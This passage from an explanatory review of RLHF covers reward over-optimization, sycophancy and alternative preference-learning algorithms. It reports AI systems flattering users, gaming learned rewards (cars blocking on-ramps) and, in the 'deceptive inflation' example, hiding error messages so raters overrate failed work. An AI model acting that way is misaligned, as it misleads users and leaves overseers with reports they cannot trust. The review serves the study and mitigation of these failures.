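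If errors are light-tailed, Gao and colleagues' decline needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality has a standard normal distribution. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored correctly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a very high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error. However high the developer sets the required score, the average quality of the answers that pass doesn't grow without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the stated distributions imply 1.)

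Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works. They acknowledge that their heavy-tailed result shows only that bad policies with high learned reward exist. Training might not find these policies, and capping the learned reward rules them out. A cap can distort the objective when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

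Over-optimization is closely related to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high learned or programmed reward without doing what the designer wanted. Reward hacking is hard to define precisely because this description also covers cases where the designer rewards the opposite of what they want. Training then produces bad behaviour, but the system hasn't exploited a reasonable reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. In RLHF, the base policy is the supervised model. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

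One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times. But training the self-driving cars to maximize average speed teaches them to block the on-ramps, so vehicles already on the highway move freely while those stuck on the ramps never arrive.

The definition fits the example about detail, where ρ is 0.99 and the true reward still falls below its starting point once β is less than 0.1. Correlation does support a guarantee close to the base policy, however. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

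gain in true reward / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in learned reward / σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

Here σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the ratio of a behaviour's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. In the example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.99 at β = 0.5, where the actual gain is 1.6. It stops guaranteeing any gain at a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, although the true reward keeps rising until 12.5 nats.

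The bound is a reason to penalize χ² instead of KL divergence. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as about 7, the logarithm of 1,000, in the KL average, but as about 1,000 in the χ² average. The χ² penalty therefore much more strongly discourages answers that the reference model almost never gives.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in an RLHF experiment that treated a large reward model as the true reward and used a smaller one for training. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so the main finding is that either penalty prevented the large drop in true reward. The researchers chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which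 a developer can't measure directly.

For tasks with many steps, they recommend comparing the situations two policies reach as well as the policies' actions in each situation, because small changes in each action can add up to very different outcomes. The distinction disappears when RLHF treats each reply as a separate problem, but it could matter for agents on long tasks.

### Stopping early and collecting new comparisons

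The simplest remedy is to stop training while the true reward is still rising. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping in time is probably one reason RLHF has worked with flawed reward models, since the true reward rises before it falls.

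Knowing when to stop optimizing is difficult because it requires a measure other than the learned reward, such as new human comparisons of successive versions of the policy. Even a much larger reward model isn't a completely safe substitute for human comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues used one as the true reward and found that, with enough optimization, a policy could exploit it.

Developers can also train a new reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an additional gain of b · d · log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, splitting the distance to the original peak into two stages would raise the gain there from 1.36 to 2.30.

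That estimate assumes that a and b stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. New comparisons also leave the constant a unchanged, so they don't remove the loss from selecting lucky errors. If raters consistently make the same mistake, they will make it again in the new comparisons.

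### Reward ensembles and robust training

Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coste and colleagues reduced reward hacking this way in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every model in the ensemble rewards it. Ensembles help with errors that differ between reward models, but they take more compute to train and run than a single model.

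Other methods keep a single reward model but allow for errors in its scores. A standard approach, distributionally robust optimization, chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimize the worst plausible regret, where regret is how far a policy's score falls below that of the best policy for the same reward.

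Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1 and B at 0, and its errors on the two answers could total up to 2. Standard robust optimization gives each answer half the time, because favoring either one exposes the policy to a larger error. Minimizing regret gives A 75% of the time because, unlike standard robust optimization, it counts the benefit the policy would miss if A were much better than its score. Minimizing regret always gives A when the possible error is small, and approaches an even split when the possible error is very large.

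Wang and colleagues turn this into a bonus added to the reward in GRPO. In their benchmark, the highest true reward reached during training was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with standard robust optimization. These results support their case against standard robust optimization, but they are peak values, and a developer still has to identify the version of the policy that reached the peak.

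The proposal by Ono and colleagues focuses on whether each update goes in the right direction. An answer's advantage here is its score minus the average score of the answers sampled for the same prompt. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training makes a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely.

The method calculates how much the final layer of the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped:

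radius = |advantage| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features.

The features are the numbers that the final layer combines into a score. An answer with a small advantage and unusual features has a small radius, so the sign of its advantage is unreliable. The method multiplies each update by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a chosen threshold. An answer with radius 2ε gets half its normal weight, and one with radius ε gets none. Below ε, the weight is negative, which slightly reverses the update.

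Ono and colleagues tested the method with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on summarization and instruction-following tasks. As judged by a larger reward model, it had a higher win rate in most settings than the alternatives, including a reward ensemble. It needs no second reward model and no access to the original comparisons. However, it detects uncertainty only in the final layer. If the reward model is confidently wrong about an answer, the radius can still be large, and the method will then rely on the wrong score.

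In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) change the reward model itself. Their model computes reward by adding up a small number of non-negative features, each with an estimate of uncertainty, to discourage reliance on superficial cues. They report less over-optimization and better results on unfamiliar data. The model still learns its features from Bradley–Terry comparisons, so it can score a cue that raters consistently favor as if it were quality.

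## Errors that raters share

When one rater picks the worse answer by accident, a few more labels on the same pair will usually correct the mistake, but if most raters pick it for the same reason, more labels will confirm the mistake. A comparison doesn't show whether an answer won on quality or because of a weakness the raters share, so the reward model learns to reward answers that win either way.

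Suppose a user states a false belief, and one answer corrects it while another agrees with it. The correction is better by one point, so raters who follow the logistic formula choose it 73% of the time. As before, flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers that to 64% without changing the order. But if raters who would have chosen the correction switch to the friendlier, agreeing answer 40% of the time, and never switch the other way, the correction wins only 44% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit then puts it 0.25 below the agreeing answer. The order reverses once the switching rate passes about 32%.

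Majority voting repairs the random errors and makes the shared one worse:

| Raters voting on the pair | Majority prefers the correction, random flips | Majority prefers the correction, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 44% |
| 5 | 75% | 39% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 11% |

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can lead raters to make the same errors, which checking how well they agree doesn't remove. In the example, dismissing raters who often disagree with the majority would remove the people most willing to correct a user.

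### From raters' choices to flattery

The shared error that researchers have studied most is a preference for answers that agree with the user, which produces a behaviour they call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined each stage of the pipeline for sycophancy.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tests five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. They also abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

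"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether raters' choices encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from these labels, which amounts to a Bradley–Terry reward model built from 23 named features. The regression predicted the preferred answer correctly in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

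Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and scored the answers with Claude 2's reward model. It gave a flattering answer a higher score than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. These flattering answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 using a related reward model.

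Crowdworkers without internet access compared the same flattering answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistaken belief, so a wish to hear their own views repeated can't fully explain their errors. Often they probably couldn't tell which answer was true. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias towards agreement, because agreement is correlated with perceived quality. This claim is too strong for the easier misconceptions, where raters mostly chose the truth, but plausible for the hard ones.

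The effect on the policy's sycophancy was mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, but they note that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

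### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes agreement more common. They start from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r̂/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

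p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

In the opening example, agreeing with the false belief scores 0.25 higher than correcting it. If the reference model agrees 10% of the time, the trained policy agrees 23% of the time at β = 0.25 and 58% at β = 0.1. If the reference model never agreed with false beliefs, the trained policy wouldn't either.

When optimization is weak, whether the policy learns to agree with users or correct them depends only on the average difference in reward between the two kinds of answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, this difference has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction. Raters can therefore favour agreement in most comparisons and still teach the policy to correct people. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against an outstanding tenth. The average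 log-odds are about −0.1, so weak optimization makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimization depends more on the highest rewards, so a few flattering answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common instead.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The same reward model can therefore have opposite effects on different questions, which helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

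Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing, β · log(m₁/m₀), which in the example is exactly the 0.25 that raters wrongly added. They haven't tested the penalty on a trained model. Applying it also requires a program that can identify both agreement and false beliefs. A policy trained with this penalty may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

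They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. An independent rater may not share that person's misconception.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that had used feedback of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

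OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time.

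Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's test sets mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

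### Flattery before preference training

Biased preferences can produce sycophancy, but a model may be sycophantic without them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. It measured how often each model gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the average over the three models.

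| Behaviour | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with an opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's largest later increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no raters. Its agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that stage.

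This is good evidence that developers can't prevent flattery by fixing the preference data alone, but weaker evidence about human raters. The developers of all three models used DPO or a similar method instead of RLHF with a separate reward model, and Tülu 3's preference labels came largely from another language model. Supervised fine-tuning data can also include answers by older assistants, which may have learned flattery from their own raters.

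In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts already contained a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pre-trained model moved towards the claimed answer, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training changed the size of the main differences between sources but almost always preserved them.

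The results were different when the researchers tested whether models give in during a conversation. After a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. In Tülu 3, this behaviour peaked after supervised fine-tuning and fell with DPO, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every training stage.

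Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Post-training makes a model much more certain of its answer, so a user's claim of the same strength changes the answer less often. A model may therefore have a low count because it is more certain of its answers, including wrong ones, and not because the user's opinion influences it less.

### Length and style

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. This is often reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information, but hurried raters may take length itself as a sign of effort or expertise. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied RLHF in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the increase in learned reward. When they trained policies on a reward that measured only length, they still got most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning, as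 measured by simulated preferences.

This means some of RLHF's apparent success came from making answers longer. However, the simulated judges were built from language models and may have shared the reward models' bias toward long answers. The experiment doesn't show how much the longer answers helped anyone.

Length bias is hard to correct because extra length can also make an answer better. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to an answer's true quality, and raters wrongly add another 0.3. The learned reward then rises by 0.5 per 100 words. Subtracting 0.5 removes the bias but also the reward for useful detail. The right correction is 0.3, but no one can work that out from the comparisons alone.

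Length correction works better in evaluation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a GPT-4 judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as its opponent's. Asking one model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the model ranking's correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

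One earlier training method, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. This only works for a bias that developers have thought of. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to reduce biases without naming them in advance. Their reward model splits its internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second network is trained to predict raters' choices from the other part, and the split is adjusted until that network fails. They report more accurate reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and flattery on mathematics and dialogue tasks.

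This method probably can't remove an error that most raters share. If length reliably predicts their choices, the second network can use it, so training would tend to move length into the part that determines the score. The method can discard features that have little to do with raters' choices, but those choices don't show which of the raters' reasons are bad.

### Answers that raters cannot check

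A rater who can't verify an answer has to judge how convincing it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

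Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and reported serious bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. It is now doubtful that ordinary RLHF produces an effect as large as the one first reported, though they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

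The incentive follows from a simple model of what raters see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues assume that raters observe only part of what an agent did and compare the returns they expect given what they saw. RLHF then maximizes

E[ the rater's estimate of the true return, given the observations ],

which can differ from the true return itself.

Suppose an agent installs software and raters see only its log. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The agent succeeds half the time, and an error message appears in the log when it fails. Raters who see a clean log think there's a 90% chance that the installation worked, so they rate it 0.9. The agent's average rating is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. If it learns to hide error messages, every log looks clean and its average rating doubles to 0.9, although it still fails half the time. Even an agent that succeeded only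 30% of the time would get 0.9 if it hid its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

In the opposite problem, overjustification, an agent does something wasteful to impress the rater. Suppose a successful agent can add a detailed report that removes the rater's last doubts but wastes user time worth 0.05. The report raises the rating from 0.9 to 0.95 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.95.

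These raters' estimates are reasonable given what they can see and what they believe about the agent, and more raters who saw and believed the same things would make the same estimates. Developers who know exactly what raters see and believe can sometimes recover the true reward from the comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases several different rewards fit the same feedback, so developers cannot tell from the feedback which one is correct.

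### Better ratings

The easiest remedy is to ask for the truth. Sharma and colleagues did this with Claude 2's reward model by adding a short exchange before each prompt, in which the user requests truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The answers this version picked were consistently less sycophantic than those the ordinary one picked. But an instruction can't give a reward model knowledge it lacks. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time from sets of 4,096 written by a model prompted to flatter. A perfect judge still did so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

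Experts know more, but they are scarce and expensive. *Whose Gold?* compares experts with crowdworkers and shows that expertise changes some labels, but it doesn't show how much a policy trained on those labels would improve.

Help from another model can make ordinary raters more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, while two language models argued for opposite answers and quoted from the text. People were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with it reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone. Neither team trained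 a policy on the improved judgements.

Raters could also wait to see the results of a response before rating it. *RLHS* (2025) by Liang, Hu and colleagues simulated chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied but the advice less useful to them. Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rated the advice largely corrected this. The evaluators in training were language models, though people preferred the resulting advice in a later test. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and in many cases nobody ever learns whether the advice was good.

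Many developers now use language models as raters, guided by written principles or rubrics rather than personal taste. Anthropic already used a model's harmlessness judgements to train Claude 2. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this approach, because explicit rules needn't reproduce people's preference for agreement. But AI raters are trained on human text and often on human ratings, and they also make their own errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded answers with repeated list items that added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Model judges have improved greatly since then, but using one model for every label creates a different risk, because it can repeat the same error throughout the dataset, whereas a thousand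 people make at least some errors independently.

### When satisfaction hides the error

Most user questions contain no false belief, and a correct answer often pleases people. A model can therefore become much more helpful overall while flattering users when they are wrong. Those users have little reason to complain, because they don't know they are wrong.

Preference tests can even favour the worse model. Suppose two versions of an assistant behave identically on 90% of prompts. On the other 10%, the user holds a false belief, which one version corrects and the other confirms. If people prefer confirmation 56% of the time, as in the opening example, and split evenly on the rest, the flattering version wins 50.6% of all comparisons. A larger test would make developers more confident in choosing it.

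The same caution applies to the InstructGPT results. Raters from outside the training group also approved of the model's outputs, so it was not fitted only to a few people's quirks, but both groups could still make the same errors. The separate count of made-up facts is better evidence about shared errors, because raters were asked about a specific fault instead of their overall preference.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason why flattery can persist through repeated training. It models a system that can't represent the difference between approval and accuracy. Flattery earns approval, which the system treats as evidence of accuracy, so in this model further feedback can sustain the flattery instead of correcting it.

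Finding such errors requires a measure that doesn't depend on approval. To test for flattery, developers can ask a model questions with known answers, add a mistaken claim by the user, and count how often the model changes its answer. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a release over the model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions than its predecessor. Such tests can find only the errors someone thought to look for, so a test for flattery would not have revealed the hidden error messages in the software example.

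## What changing the preference model or the algorithm gains

If RLHF's assumptions about raters made language models much worse, a method that dropped one of them should produce a clearly better model. Researchers have built many such methods since 2023. A fair test would compare the new method with a well-tuned standard one, train both on the same comparisons, and add no artificial errors to the labels. Few published tests do all of this, and those that come closest show little or no gain.

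### Learning without scores

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the assumption that one reward explains the choices. Developers train a network that reads two answers together and outputs the probability that a rater prefers the first. These probabilities don't have to come from a difference between two scores, so they can run in a circle. Training then looks for a policy that no rival can beat:

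π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The two policies are the players in a game, and their win rates add up to 100%. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

For the five raters who ranked three answers in the discussion of pooling, the Nash policy always gives A, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Since A beats B 60% of the time, a direct test would show a clear gain. When preferences are cyclic, a direct test can show no gain. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, although A loses to C. The Nash policy gives C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each. It wins exactly 50% of comparisons against a policy that always answers A.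 Its advantage is that no policy can win more than 50% against it.

With a KL penalty for both players, the solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/β),

so an answer's win rate against the current policy replaces the learned reward. That win rate changes as the policy changes, and simple self-play can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, avoid this by taking a trial step, measuring win rates against the trial policy, and using them to redo the step from the original position.

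In the EGPO experiments, one fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters served as the source of true preferences and another as the starting policy. The best EGPO policies beat the starting policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues. The comparison included only Nash-type methods, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats standard RLHF.

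Zhou and colleagues also report that one method did worse than Nash-MD against the starting policy but beat Nash-MD directly. They call this non-transitive, but it isn't a cycle, and even a cycle between policies wouldn't rule out a single ranking of answers. Suppose three policies each give three answers equally often. The answers have qualities of 2, 4 and 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. Raters who always choose the better answer will prefer the first policy to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

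*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents the method that beat Nash-MD. The method regularly replaces both the opponent and the reference model with the current policy, so that the KL penalty no longer keeps training from reaching the equilibrium of the unpenalized game. After three rounds of safety training, GPT-4o preferred the policy to the supervised model in 79.5% of comparisons and the supervised model in 9.6%. In a separate experiment on general ability, four rounds raised a Llama 3 8B model's average score on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0. These comparisons with the supervised model show that the training works, but not how much of the gain comes from dropping Bradley–Terry.

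### Preferences close to certainty

In 2023, Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified another possible problem with the Bradley–Terry formula. To reproduce a win rate p, the gap between two scores must be log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a win rate of 99% and infinite for 100%. The exact KL-penalized solution multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), so if the gap is infinite, no positive β can keep the policy close to the reference model. Observed win rates of 100% are common in preference data because every pair labeled only once has one.

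Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the win rate itself instead of its log-odds. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimizes

(log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

DPO can always lower its loss on a single-label pair by making the rejected answer rarer. IPO has a finite target, and its loss rises if training goes past it. The table shows the resulting odds for two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with β = 0.5.

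| Share of raters choosing the better answer | Odds with Bradley–Terry | Odds with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 7.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 99% | 9,801 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 99.9% | about a million to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.7 to 1 |

A developer using IPO could choose a smaller β to get stronger preferences, but the odds would still have a limit. The argument applies more to DPO than to two-stage RLHF. Azar and colleagues suggest that reward models usually fit their training data imperfectly, which keeps the reward gaps finite. They tested IPO only on small synthetic problems.

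### A comparison that changes one thing at a time

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) tested both changes by fine-tuning the language model Pythia-2.8B on two public dialogue datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A judge model relabelled the comparisons and evaluated the trained policies, so the researchers knew the true preferences exactly.

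They trained policies with PPO to maximize the win rate, its logarithm or its log-odds, each at four values of β. The preferences came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, from a network that reads both answers together, or from the judge itself. Standard RLHF combines log-odds with a Bradley–Terry reward model. For each source of preferences, the table gives the highest win rate over the starting model among the 12 combinations of objective and β.

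| Source of preferences during training | Anthropic data | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Network that reads both answers | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| The judge itself | 68.4% | 66.7% |

Standard RLHF had the highest figure in both columns, though its lead is no larger than the reported uncertainty of about one percentage point. On the Anthropic data, the network that reads both answers agreed with the judge 85.2% of the time and the reward model 81.4%, but the more accurate network didn't produce a better policy. Even training on the judge's own preferences, which removes all error in the preference model, brought no gain.

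The exact solutions predict much larger improvements from RLHF than these experiments achieved. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that PPO often failed to optimize its objective. On the Anthropic data, changing only β moved standard RLHF's win rate between 54.6% and 70.5%, with no consistent upward or downward trend. Across all settings, lower training loss was associated with a higher test win rate (p < 0.001), while the choice of objective, β and source of preferences had no significant relationship with win rate.

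Some of that correlation is built in, since the training objective is a form of estimated win rate minus a penalty. Three settings have the same win rate, 69.94%, which suggests either a copying error or policies that collapsed onto the same answers. The experiment used one small model and one implementation of PPO, so a better optimizer might still reveal an advantage for the other preference models.

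### Single judgements and regret

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no comparisons. Each answer has one label, good or bad. KTO computes an implied reward, r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and compares it with a reference point z, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It then maximizes

λ_good · σ(β(r − z)) for good answers and λ_bad · σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones.

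The S-shaped curve comes from Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses. It flattens at both ends, so an example that strongly contradicts the policy has little effect. This protects against wrong labels but can keep the policy from learning from correct labels on difficult examples. A larger λ_bad represents loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

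Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it doesn't need paired answers. This doesn't show that loss aversion explains raters' choices, since KTO weights desirable and undesirable answers equally by default. The researchers also conclude that no single loss function is best everywhere. KTO's practical benefit is that developers can use feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, which are easier to collect than comparisons.

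Contrastive preference learning replaces partial return with the regret model. Hejna and colleagues introduced it in 2023, using a known result about policies that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. For the best such policy, the optimal advantage of an action equals α · log π(a|s), where α is the weight of the bonus. The method substitutes this into the preference formula:

P(rater prefers segment 1) = σ(Σ γ^t · α log π(a_t|s_t) over segment 1 − the same sum over segment 2).

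Maximizing the probability of the observed choices trains the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In simulated robot tasks, this method generally matched or beat methods that learned a reward first. But the simulated raters judged by regret, as the method assumes, so the test favoured it. When raters compare two single replies to the same prompt, adding the reference model to the formula gives the DPO formula.

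### Correcting for noise and a wrong formula

Other researchers keep a simple reward model and try to reduce the damage when it's wrong. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, first train a more flexible auxiliary model of raters' choices. When fitting the simple model, they subtract the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the observed pairs and add back the average predicted loss over fresh pairs from the reference model. If the reference model is known, these two terms cancel on average, so the fit has the same target but depends less on which pairs were sampled.

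The claim about reduced variance passes a simple check. With a perfect auxiliary model, the correction removes the variation caused by pairs differing in their average effect on the fit. If the simple model is exactly right, every pair's average effect is zero, so there is nothing to remove. The correction should therefore help only when the simple model is wrong.

Their further claim, that lower variance leads to a better policy, doesn't hold in general. If a wrong formula ranks two answers in the wrong order even with unlimited data, a noisy fit will sometimes rank them correctly by chance, and a less noisy fit will do so less often. The theorem therefore depends on its extra regularity conditions, and even under those conditions the error from the wrong formula remains.

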